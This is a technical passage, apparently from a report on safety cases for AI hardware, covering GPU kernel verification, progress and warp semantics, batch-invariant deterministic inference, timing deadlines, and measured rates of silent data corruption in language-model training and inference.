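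Even a compiler without bugs can invalidate a proof if the PTX contains *undefined behaviour*, an operation for which PTX guarantees nothing. Koska and colleagues give an example with two locations, x and y, that both start at 0:

- Thread 0 reads x. If it finds 1, it makes an invalid memory access. Otherwise it writes 1 to y.
- Thread 1 reads y and copies the value into x.

If each thread runs in the order written, thread 0 never reads 1 from x, because the 1 could come only from its own later write to y. But the compiler may move that write ahead of the read of x. Thread 1 can then copy the 1 from y into x before thread 0 reads x, and thread 0 makes the invalid access. A proof that assumes the written order within each thread would not cover this case, so Koska and colleagues assume that their kernels contain no undefined behaviour.

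One suggestion is to model the machine code (SASS) instead, since it already includes all the compiler's changes. The proof would then not depend on trusting ptxas, but someone would first need an accurate description of SASS and would have to repeat the proof for each version of the compiled kernel.

### Testing the compiled kernel

RESOLVE, the system that Vedadi Gargary and colleagues built, starts from the machine code, so its tests include whatever the compiler and the chip did. It works in three stages:

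1. It runs a kernel several times on the same input and delays selected memory accesses. If any bit of the result changes, the outcome depends on timing.
2. AI agents rewrite the kernel and a trusted reference with as little parallelism as possible. RESOLVE accepts a rewrite only if it matches the original bit for bit on every test.
3. The agents translate both rewrites into a language for verification and prove that the two compute the same formula over the reals.

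The proof covers the translated programs, and only tests connect them to the kernels that people will run. This is weaker than a direct proof, but RESOLVE can handle kernels that no verifier supports. Of 14 AI-written kernels that went through all three stages, 11 passed. Two others did nothing, yet had passed the benchmark's tests, which only require answers to be close enough.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues measured how well the delays work by having an agent plant synchronisation errors in working kernels. RESOLVE caught 92 of the 143 errors. Of the 51 it missed, 28 never changed the final answer, 20 involved threads in the same warp, which the tool can't delay separately, and 3 were in code that never ran.

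Those planted errors were probably easier to find than real ones. All but two of the 92 showed up without delays. But when RESOLVE tested three very large kernels from real projects, it found four previously unreported problems, three of which appeared consistently only with delays. Two of the four were clear bugs, both in a kernel called LUCE that runs all 24 layers of a language model in one launch. In one, a thread block resets a shared counter while other blocks may already be using it. In the other, several blocks write to the same temporary storage.

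### The evidence at each layer

| Layer | What must be true | Available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel's PTX | It computes the intended formula under every schedule | Proofs with Volta, SentryWard or Lean | Coverage of other sizes and closed libraries |
| Arithmetic | Rounding stays within the allowed error | Order-independent bounds and models of matrix units | A proof that joins these to the kernel proofs |
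| PTX memory rules | The verifier's rules allow everything that PTX allows | NVIDIA's documents and formal model | Clear rules for undefined behaviour |
| PTX to machine code | The compiler preserves what the proof relied on | Tests of the compiled kernel and random tests of compilers | A proof, and full documentation of SASS |
| Machine code to chip | The chip follows the memory model | Litmus tests and runs with delays | Evidence about orderings that never came up |

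A safety case should name the evidence for each layer separately, because a strong proof about the PTX doesn't make up for an untested compiler.

### Proof or testing

Donaldson has spent years on both methods. GPUVerify handled most of the kernels in public benchmark collections and found several real races. But when it failed, users got a warning that looked like a real bug, and a small change to the kernel or the solver could determine whether a proof succeeded. He turned to random testing around 2014 because it worked on very large programs and found bugs that developers would fix, though he points out that it guarantees nothing.

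Donaldson now expects AI to make proofs take much less work, because a language model can suggest thousands of proof steps and a checker will reject the wrong ones. He is less hopeful about fully automatic tools, since AI can't reduce the number of states they have to search. A proof checker also won't detect errors in the specification. With colleagues at Imperial and EPFL, he has started a project called Keystone to verify the software that serves language models. This software has an unusually clear specification because the model's next output is a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text.

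Proving that synchronisation inside a kernel is correct already looks worth the effort. SentryWard took a median of about 15 seconds per kernel it verified and found an error that 1,534 tests had missed. Nobody outside NVIDIA has a full enough description of the compiler or the chip to prove anything about them, so testing is the only realistic option there.

A team can use both by verifying the PTX and then testing the compiled kernel, with delays, on the type of chip it will deploy. It should ship the machine code it tested. If it ships only PTX, the driver on each machine will compile the kernel again, possibly with a different compiler version.

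## Checking assumptions about scheduling, batching and timing

The Lean proofs by Koska and colleagues show that a kernel gives the right answer if it finishes, but a safety case usually needs more than that. The claim that a GPU "runs the kernel correctly" often combines three separate assumptions:

1. Progress: a thread that waits for another thread doesn't wait forever.
2. Order: the result doesn't depend on which thread runs first, or on what else the machine is computing.
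3. Timing: the result arrives before its deadline.

Assumptions about repeatable results, progress and deadlines can each fail on their own. If threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, the kernel always ends, but the total may change from run to run. A kernel that hangs fails to make progress, but it doesn't return a wrong number. A guarantee of progress means that a thread won't wait forever, but it could still wait an hour and miss a deadline.

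### Whether waiting threads eventually run

Suppose a kernel has 100 thread blocks, but the chip has room for only 80 at a time. Partway through, every block has to wait for all the others to catch up, so each one adds 1 to a counter and waits for the counter to reach 100. The first 80 blocks keep their places on the chip while they wait, so the other 20 can't start, and the counter stays at 80. The same program would finish on a chip with room for 100 blocks.

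Vendors promise little about such cases. Sorensen, Salvador and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Testing GPU Workgroup Progress Models*, note that two major programming frameworks, Vulkan and Apple's Metal, guarantee almost nothing about progress between blocks. CUDA, NVIDIA's own framework, does make some promises, which depend on special hardware. Programmers have relied on unofficial guarantees since at least 2010, and researchers have proposed several descriptions of what GPUs really provide:

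| Progress model | Blocks that will keep getting time to run |
|---|---|
| Occupancy-bound execution | Every block that has started |
| HSA | The lowest-numbered block that hasn't finished |
| Linear occupancy-bound execution | Every block that has started, and every block with a lower number than one of those |

None of these models guarantees that the 100-block kernel will finish if the 20 blocks left over have the highest numbers. Occupancy-bound execution is enough when all the blocks have already started. The HSA rule is enough when each block waits only for blocks with lower numbers, because the lowest-numbered block remaining can always finish.

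Sorensen and colleagues generated 483 small programs that must finish under a fair scheduler but could hang under a weaker one, and ran them on eight GPUs from five vendors. All eight behaved consistently with the first two models. However, GPUs from Apple and ARM hung on programs that must finish under the linear model, which earlier work had suggested current GPUs also follow.

A team can test its own kernel, with a time limit to catch hangs, by launching more blocks than the chip can hold at once or by running the kernel while another program occupies part of the chip. A compiler update can change how many blocks fit, because that number depends on how much fast memory each block uses.

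A simple way to avoid the problem is to end the kernel where the blocks would have waited and launch a second kernel once the first has finished. Each extra launch takes time, so some developers put many layers into one kernel. Splitting up LUCE, the single-launch kernel mentioned earlier, would remove its main advantage.

### What the threads of a warp do together

NVIDIA now documents that the threads of a warp may advance independently, even when they follow the same path through the program. Programmers long assumed that these threads move in lockstep. The difference matters for warp primitives, operations that several threads carry out jointly, such as summing one number from each thread or multiplying matrices in a matrix unit. Chen, Cogumbreiro and colleagues (2026), in *WarpDRF*, found warp primitives in 6,061 of the 27,383 functions they disassembled from cuBLAS.

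Programmers sometimes wrongly assume that exchanging values between threads also orders the threads' memory accesses. CUDA's shuffle operation passes values directly between threads, but if one thread writes to shared memory before the shuffle, the others may still read the old contents afterward. Chen and colleagues found this error in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, and its developers have since added the missing barrier.

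Code may also assume that threads on the same path reach a primitive together. If only 16 of 32 threads take part in a sum, the result leaves out the other 16 threads' numbers. Chen and colleagues generated random programs full of branches and loops, counted how many threads took part in each primitive, and compared the counts with those from a reference interpreter. They ran 10,000 programs for each of three rules about where primitives may appear, on 16 combinations of chip and programming framework.

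| Where the programs used warp primitives | Combinations with no mismatches |
|---|---|
| Only where the whole warp is together | 16 of 16 |
| Also inside branches and loops that only some threads enter | 14 of 16 |
| Also where different cases of a switch statement merge | 10 of 16 |

The two chips that failed in the middle row were the two programmed through CUDA, and each had 747 mismatches. Chen and colleagues looked for a weaker rule that would describe what these chips do with part of a warp, but couldn't find one.

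A primitive that only part of a warp executes can also disrupt another that the whole warp should execute. In one test on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, half the threads ran more iterations of a pair of nested loops than the other half. All 32 threads should have been together on four of the iterations, but the primitive counted only 16 on each. When Chen and colleagues compiled the same source code for a newer target, the primitive counted 32. They traced the difference to the PTX that the compiler produced, so the configuration should include the compilation target.

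To test real code, they built a checker for the strictest rule and ran it on the 95 llama.cpp kernels that use warp primitives. The checker passed 65 automatically, and they cleared another 12 by manual inspection. Twelve of the remaining 18 fail only if an invalid number (a NaN) reaches the step that chooses between a model's experts. The other six contain confirmed data races with three different causes.

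The obvious design rule is to call warp primitives only when the whole warp is executing together, and to add an explicit barrier wherever threads also share memory. The evidence is good but limited. Chen and colleagues proved that the rule gives predictable results if the chip behaves as their model requires. The 160,000 runs without a mismatch support that condition, but each test ran a single warp and checked only which threads took part. The CUDA tests used a desktop card and an embedded board, so a team that deploys on data-centre GPUs should repeat them on those GPUs.

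### How other people's requests can change an answer

*Atomic additions* let many threads add to one shared total in whatever order they finish. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that they are usually not the reason language models give different answers to the same prompt, although many people had blamed them. Running a language model normally involves no atomic additions, because programmers can keep the chip busy without them. When the same GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, it returns the same bits every time.

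What changes is the batch. A server handles many requests together, and the library picks a different way to divide up the sums depending on how many there are. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers to add up:

- With one request, there is too little work to go round, so the library splits the row between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d).
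- With four requests, each processor can take whole rows, so the library computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

If the numbers are 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴, their float32 sum is 1 with one request and 0 with four. The number of requests determines the order of addition, but the contents of the other requests don't enter the calculation. Users can't see or control how many requests there are, so to them the answer appears to vary at random. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the maintainers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopts the same explanation.

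Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), and asked the model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

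Either wording is fine for a biography, but the same thing can happen wherever two tokens have nearly equal scores, and every later token depends on the ones before it. If a model is almost evenly balanced between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it, the amount of traffic on the server could determine which it does.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if it gives a request exactly the same result regardless of the batch's size or the request's position in it. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the three kinds of operation that add up long sums with batch-invariant versions. For matrix multiplication, they used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Attention was harder because its sums run over all the preceding text and usually need splitting. They fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces,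 so a text of 1,000 tokens always divides into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Thinking Machines Lab hadn't put much effort into optimising the kernels, but later measurements don't clearly show a smaller slowdown. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in the throughput of Llama-3 models on H100s when SGLang's deterministic mode is on. Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74% with the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving program.

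Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the batch size fixed. Their system, CoRun, processes each new prompt by itself. It then generates the answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Most fast kernels give a request the same result in any position when the batch size is fixed, so CoRun can keep using them. It replaces or restricts only the exceptions, such as sums across several GPUs. On three large models, its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels.

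CoRun suits a busy server. With only one active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant kernels when it padded the batch to more than 64 places.

To check for batch effects, a team can run each prompt alone and again in a full batch, then compare the results bit for bit. Zhao and colleagues did this with 32 prompts on each model and found no differences. They generated at most eight tokens per prompt, which would have been far too few for comparing text alone, since the Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens. But they also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, and a rounding difference can change those probabilities long before it changes any words.

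### Splitting a model across several GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't keep the order of addition the same when the number of GPUs changes. Large models often use *tensor parallelism*, which divides each layer's weights among several GPUs. For some layers, each GPU adds up its share of a sum, and the GPUs then combine their totals. With eight terms, one GPU might add them from left to right, while two GPUs would add four each and then add the two results.

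Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by always adding in pairs:

((1st + 2nd) + (3rd + 4th)) + ((5th + 6th) + (7th + 8th))

One GPU can do all of this, two can each take half, or four can each take one pair. The grouping and the roundings stay the same in every case.

The tests covered four models on mathematics problems, with up to four different GPU counts and three batch sizes. On one problem set, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different answers per problem across the 12 combinations with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels and 1 with the new method. The other models also gave a single answer per problem with the new method.

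| Method | What can vary without changing the answer | Reported cost compared with ordinary kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Batch size | 62% more time |
| Batch-invariant mode in SGLang | Batch size | Up to 52% lower throughput |
| Batch-invariant mode in vLLM | Batch size | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Zhang and colleagues' kernels | Batch size and number of GPUs | 22% to 63% more time |

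The measurements used different models, chips and workloads, so the table doesn't rank the methods. Zhang and colleagues, for example, measured overhead on an 8-billion-parameter model with four NVIDIA H20 GPUs.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that changing the type of chip can significantly change a model's responses, as can changing the batch size or the number of GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a replacement for a model's linear layers, which do most of its matrix multiplication. The replacement gave bit-for-bit identical results on three GPU architectures for every matrix shape tested, but a whole model also contains other operations.

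Most of these guarantees therefore apply to one configuration. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the chip, kernel versions, number formats and number of GPUs from their guarantee. *BlockLock* (2026), which also fixes the shape of the batch, lists the hardware, software, precision and parallel layout in the formal statement of its guarantee. A safety case could include that list unchanged in a premise record.

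Fixing the order of arithmetic operations helps a safety case because users then get the same answers that testers saw, regardless of traffic, although those answers can still be wrong. For a small network, integer arithmetic or a proof that holds for any order removes the need to fix the order.

### Whether the answer arrives in time

A server that gives the same answer every time can still vary in how long it takes. Because CoRun processes new prompts one by one, a short request that arrives behind a very long one has to wait for it. The wait can't change the answer, but it could make a control system miss a deadline.

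Other people's requests can also force the server to use slower code. Zhao and colleagues saw this with DeepSeek-V3 under vLLM's ordinary scheduler. The server normally saves time by replaying a recorded sequence of kernels instead of launching each one separately, but it couldn't do this for the model's attention step when a batch mixed new prompts with answers already in progress. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a more drastic case, where one request for reproducible output forced the whole batch to use batch-invariant kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

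The usual evidence about timing is a set of measurements and their maximum. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example needs a steering command every 50 milliseconds. Its engineers time a million commands, which takes about 14 hours, and the slowest takes 41 milliseconds. The GPU met the deadline throughout the test, but a later command could still take longer than 50 milliseconds.

Even if conditions never change, a million commands without a miss give 95% confidence only that the rate of misses is below about 3 in a million. At 20 commands a second, a rate just under that would mean a late command roughly every four and a half hours. The calculation also treats the commands as independent, but delays tend to cluster because whatever slows one command is often still there for the next, so the million measurements may cover only a few hundred different situations.

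Conditions change when someone adds a second network to the same GPU, a driver update alters how programs take turns, or the chip slows its clock on a hot day. The 9 milliseconds to spare don't guarantee meeting the deadline, because that margin isn't based on the size of the worst delay.

To prove a maximum time, the team would need to know how the GPU chooses which block to run next, how programs share its memory, and the most work each other program can submit. NVIDIA's public documents don't provide all of this. Reserving the GPU for one program makes the timing easier to study because it removes the competing work, but the team would still need the rules missing from those documents.

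In a useful timing test, engineers try to make the system miss a deadline. They can run other programs that compete for the GPU and its memory, start them when they are most likely to cause delays, use the largest inputs the system accepts and let the chip get hot. A single late command disproves the timing assumption. If no command is late, the engineers can report the test conditions and the longest time observed in the safety case, but they shouldn't present that time as the maximum possible.

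The robot's designers can avoid relying on the GPU's timing by adding a watchdog. The emergency-stop program, which runs on a separate processor in this version of the robot, starts a timer for each command and applies the brakes if the command doesn't arrive within 50 milliseconds, including when a kernel hangs. The program also has to reject late commands, since a steering command based on an old camera image could be worse than none.

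The safety argument then depends on the timer, the stop program and the brakes, which are much simpler to analyse than a GPU. The team still has to establish how quickly the stop program reacts, because seL4's proofs don't cover timing. If the GPU is often late, the robot will stop too often to be useful, but it will stop safely. This design works only for machines that can stop safely. An aircraft in flight can't, so it would need a simpler controller that can take over.

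## Estimating how often a chip silently computes a wrong result

Estimating how often silent data corruption happens requires monitoring thousands of chips for months. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes AEGIS, a program that checked ByteDance's training of language models for 35 million GPU-hours and detected 18 cases of silent data corruption.

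### Permanent and transient faults

A *transient fault* is a one-time disturbance in a healthy chip, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. A *permanent fault* is a lasting physical defect in the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three causes of permanent faults: manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear.

A permanent fault may cause only occasional errors. Suppose a defect slows down one wire in a multiplier. The signal arrives late only when the numbers being multiplied use that wire and the chip is hot or its voltage is low. These errors look like transient faults, but they will keep occurring until somebody replaces the chip.

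Transient faults increase with total hours of use, regardless of which chips are used. The number of errors from permanent faults depends mainly on how many defective chips a fleet contains and how long they stay in it. Meta puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with the one per million it had previously seen from random bit flips. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so neither can be used as an hourly rate.

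Every fault that AEGIS confirmed seems to have been permanent. Each recurred on the same GPU, after anything from seconds to days.

### What error-correcting memory covers

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each piece of data and uses them to check the data when the chip reads it back. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three or more can go undetected, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

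Extra bits stored with data can reveal memory errors because the data should come out exactly as it went in. A multiplier's output is supposed to differ from its inputs, so the inputs' extra bits can't be used to check it. If the multiplier returns a wrong product, memory will store it without detecting an error. The general remedy is to do every calculation twice and compare the answers, which doubles the work, or three times to find out which answer is right. Chip makers therefore protect memory thoroughly and leave much of the arithmetic logic unprotected.

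Protected memory can fail too. In one AEGIS case, a single bit flipped in a GPU's main memory, and Lei and colleagues suspect that the error correction that should have repaired it had failed. They saw no corruption in the links between GPUs, where several layers of checks protect the data.

### How AEGIS checks a calculation

AEGIS checks matrix multiplications with *checksums*, an old technique that computes the same totals in two ways. Suppose a GPU multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

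1. The GPU computes the product, whose rows are (19, 22) and (43, 50). These rows add up to 41 and 93.
2. It separately adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15.
3. It multiplies A by those two totals. The results are 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which match.

If a fault had turned the 50 into 54, the second row would have added up to 97 instead of 93. The check adds relatively little computation for large matrices because step 3 multiplies A by a single column.

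With floating-point numbers, the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, so AEGIS needs a threshold. Rounding the product to bfloat16 would create differences large enough to hide many faults, so AEGIS adds up the float32 totals inside the matrix unit, before that rounding. When Lei and colleagues injected errors, checksums of the bfloat16 results detected them comparably well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. AEGIS also adjusts its threshold based on recent differences between the totals.

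AEGIS treats a difference above the threshold only as a suspected fault. It saves the necessary inputs and outputs, repeats that part of the calculation when the GPU is idle, and reports a fault only if the bits differ. This check requires bitwise reproducible kernels.

AEGIS's other main method relies on calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results after running the model, then recompute them when working out how to change its weights. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint and compares the two. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. The comparison covers more kinds of operation than the checksums, which ByteDance applied to only a sample of multiplications to save time.

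Both methods compare a GPU's answer with a second answer from the same GPU, so they can miss a fault that produces the same error twice. Lei and colleagues report that every fault they observed was intermittent, which may be partly because their method can miss consistent faults. AEGIS also compares checksum differences across GPUs, but it warns only about extreme ones, such as a difference a million times larger than usual.

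Integer networks are easier to check. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a checker that needs no threshold because its arithmetic is exact. A fault in the checker itself can still cause a false alarm, according to the paper.

### What 35 million GPU-hours turned up

The 18 incidents involved 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible training failure, such as a *loss* (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) that was no longer a number. The other 15 would have gone unnoticed without AEGIS. Running AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

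All of the GPUs had passed stress tests before they joined the cluster. Lei and colleagues later ran the vendor's thorough diagnostics, which take hours, on eight machines that had produced silent errors. The diagnostics found two of the eight. AEGIS found all eight when each machine ran a training job ten times.

An earlier study found that such diagnostics catch about 70% of faulty machines. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to the initial screening, which had already removed the GPUs these tests are good at catching. AEGIS's perfect score should also be given less weight, because AEGIS had probably identified many of those machines in the first place.

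The faults were hard to reproduce. One GPU trained the same small model 50 times under identical settings and made an error in only one run. Lei and colleagues traced the error to a matrix multiplication and found that it occurred only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. In another case, the errors came from the matrix unit in one part of the chip, while the ordinary arithmetic circuits beside it gave correct answers for the same inputs. A GPU with a memory fault passed every offline test after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

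Lei and colleagues also quote an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹. They repeated the faulty multiplication about 920,000 times on that one GPU and saw three different wrong results. Even one bad run in 920,000 would be a rate of about 10⁻⁶, more than 500 times the quoted rate, so the quoted rate can't be per run. It might be per output value or per arithmetic operation, but they don't specify. Either way, it describes one kernel on a GPU already known to be faulty, not the chance that a GPU picked from the fleet makes an error, so it would be wrong to use it as ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula.

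### From 18 incidents to a rate

A fleet-wide rate comes from dividing the hours by the incidents:

35,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 18 incidents ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per detected incident

Ten thousand GPUs run for 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so a job of that size would have a detected incident about every 8 days.

The count of 18 incidents is small, so another 35 million GPU-hours might have produced 12 or 25. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 18 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10.7 to 28.4 for the expected number. Dividing 35 million GPU-hours by those limits gives one incident every 1.2 to 3.3 million GPU-hours, or every 5 to 14 days on 10,000 GPUs.

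The table applies the same calculation to other ways of counting.

| What is counted | Number | GPU-hours for each | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detected incidents | 18 | 1.9 million | 1.2 to 3.3 million |
| Faulty GPUs | 13 | 2.7 million | 1.6 to 5.1 million |
| Incidents in the first half of the deployment | 13 | 1.3 million | 0.8 to 2.5 million |
| Incidents in the second half | 5 | 3.5 million | 1.5 to 10.8 million |

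The interval in the first row is too narrow because the incidents weren't independent. Five of the 18 occurred on GPUs that had already had one. A repeat on a bad GPU provides little evidence about how many other GPUs are bad, so the data contain less information than 18 independent incidents would. Counting faulty GPUs instead gives an interval that is wider relative to its estimate, but it measures how many GPUs are faulty rather than how often incidents occur.

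Clustering also makes the average misleading for small systems. At 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident, a server with eight GPUs would average one incident about every 28 years. But most such servers would probably never have one, while a server with a bad GPU might have one every few days until somebody replaced the GPU.

The rate probably wasn't constant either. ByteDance removed faulty GPUs as AEGIS found them, and the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half to 5 in the second. If the rate were constant and incidents were independent, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in ten, so these figures alone aren't enough to show that the rate fell. But removing bad chips should lower the rate. The first-half figure is therefore a better guide than the overall average to a newly assembled cluster, and the second-half figure is a better guide to a cluster where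 faulty chips have been found and removed for months. Wear could raise the rate again later.

Finally, the calculation counts only the incidents that AEGIS detected. It could have missed others for several reasons:

- AEGIS checked only a sample of the multiplications with checksums. Checking all of them slowed training by up to 2.6% in tests on as many as 1,024 GPUs.
- It didn't check some simpler operations, or calculations outside the main body of the model. Other methods found one more faulty GPU there.
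- It could miss errors below its threshold, and errors that a GPU repeated exactly.
- One GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but offline tests never reproduced a fault.

The detected rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate of silent corruption in this fleet, and nobody knows how much higher the true rate was. An unscreened fleet might have a higher rate. Lei and colleagues don't name the GPU model, so a safety case can't present the figure as the failure rate of an H100 or any other specific chip.

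Older figures from other companies look similar but measure different things. In 2023, Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. In 2024, Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. That is one interruption every 9 days, or one per about 3.5 million GPU-hours if all 16,000 GPUs ran throughout. But Meta's figure covers only errors that interrupted training, and most of the AEGIS incidents did not interrupt it.

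### What the wrong values look like

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) studied the errors that faulty circuits cause. They simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and forced one point in the circuit at a time to stay at 0 or 1. They ran 63 small test programs on the simulated GPU and compared each program's output with the correct one. The simulations took more than three million simulator-hours.

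About 25,000 of the simulated runs ended in silent corruption, with 600 million wrong values among them.

| What replaced the correct value | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or NaN (an invalid number) | 1.01% |

Many training programs check for NaN and infinity because the check takes almost no compute. These results suggest that these checks miss most silent corruption. A monitor that flags unusually large values would also miss the zeros.

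However, 1.01% is the share of wrong values, not of faults. Corrupted runs contained about 24,000 wrong values on average, and a check needs to find only one NaN among them to detect the fault. In ByteDance's deployment, 3 of the 18 incidents caused visible failures. NaN checks may therefore catch well over 1% of faults, but both studies suggest they aren't enough on their own.

The results also challenge a common way of testing whether software tolerates faults, which is to flip one random bit in one random value. Tung and colleagues found a different pattern:

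- Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip events. Studies of CPUs had reported 72% to 98%.
- The low bits of a number flipped most often, and the exponent bits least.
- Wrong values often appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8th or 16th position, probably because the threads of a warp share circuits.
- Faults in the control logic, which schedules the work, often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processors.

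A checker that catches single flipped bits may therefore miss more realistic faults. For example, if a control fault kept both a matrix product and its checksum from being written, both totals could read as zero, and the check would pass.

The large share of zeros is probably due partly to the test set-up. The test programs started with output memory full of zeros, so a calculation that never ran left zeros behind. Real programs reuse memory, so the same fault could leave old results that look plausible.

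The simulation also covered only points stuck at 0 or 1, and its model had two processors, while a data-centre GPU has many more. It left out slow wires, which can cause intermittent errors like those AEGIS found. Tung and colleagues argue that most such errors would spread through the same circuits as errors from stuck points and look much the same at the output. That seems reasonable, but they haven't tested it.

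### What faults do to a trained model

Researchers inject faults into training to find out how much harm these errors do. Tyagi and colleagues took error patterns from a simulated H100 and injected them into 7,664 training runs of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. In each run, one of 16 GPUs had a permanent fault that became active in a set fraction of training steps.

They measured each finished model's *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters.

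| Number format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | about 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | about 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit | about 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Crashes are expensive, but they are safer than silent damage because developers notice them. Training in 8-bit did best by that measure, since it almost always either crashed or finished normally. Float16 training crashed least often but produced the most damaged models. When the fault was active in every step, the typical float16 model was nearly normal, but the worst 5% had a perplexity of at least 192, compared with 28.5 for a model trained without faults.

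Faults active in no more than one step in 100 had no measurable effect on perplexity. Harm began at around one step in 20. This is reassuring because most real faults seem to be active much less often.

But some GPT-2 Medium models with nearly normal perplexity scored lower than fault-free models on two tests of language understanding, and their weights had drifted steadily away from those of a fault-free run. A developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed either problem.

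Researchers disagree about where faults do the most harm. Training has a forward pass, which runs the model, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change.

- Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in matrix instructions while training on a single GPU. Almost all the measurable harm to the loss came from the backward pass, and only flips in exponent bits mattered.
- Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the calculated weight changes did little harm, while errors in the forward pass and in other parts of the backward pass did more.
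- Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, corrupted the outputs of each part of the model in turn. In the forward pass, the most lasting harm came from errors in the calculations that decide which words attend to which. Those errors barely changed the loss at first.

The studies disagree partly because their set-ups differed. Tyagi and colleagues averaged the weight changes over 16 GPUs, which diluted an error on one of them. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so there was no averaging to dilute an error. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time, a far larger disturbance than a single bad instruction.

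Averaging doesn't always help. When the total size of the weight changes gets too large, training programs usually divide every change by that total. If a fault makes one change infinite, the total is infinite too, and dividing by it turns every ordinary change into zero. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this on one GPU and point out that in a large cluster it would throw away every GPU's work for that step.

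They also tested a remedy that watches for sudden jumps in the size of the updates and repeats any suspicious step. This brought the final loss back to normal on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and slowed training by about 1%. However, they switched the fault off before repeating each step, and a real fault might recur.

All of these studies used small models, and most injected faults far more often than they occur in practice. They show which faults are dangerous, but not how likely it is that a large model has been damaged. To estimate that, a safety case has to rely on evaluations of the finished model. Any damage from training is in the weights by then, so evaluations can detect it if they test the affected ability or behaviour.

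### Faults while the model is in use

Evaluations can't detect hardware faults that develop after they are run. A faulty GPU in a server may give wrong answers to everyone whose requests it handles until somebody takes it out of service. Meta warns that such errors can affect thousands of users and bypass rules on privacy or integrity.

ByteDance's rate is for training, and applying it to inference (running a finished model) requires further assumptions. The AEGIS faults depended on the kernel and the range of numbers, and both differ between training and inference. Inference also doesn't normally compute intermediate results twice, so AEGIS's most productive method would need extra computation there.

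Fault-injection studies give some idea of which faults matter most. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three open language models on 13 kinds of task. The models were most vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token, because everything after that depends on the result. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the two, which adds little computation when the answer is long but would not catch a fault that starts later.

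Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the instructions of an A100 as it ran six small models. This method can also reveal crashes, which often don't show up when a model's numbers are changed directly. They found that vulnerability depends on the model's size and design and on the difficulty of the task. But they count any change in the output as silent corruption, even if only one token differs. A fault that changed "Queens, New York" to "New York City" in a biography of Feynman would count the same as one that made a model answer a dangerous request. A safety case needs an estimate of how often faults cause harmful changes, which this count doesn't provide.

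### TPUs

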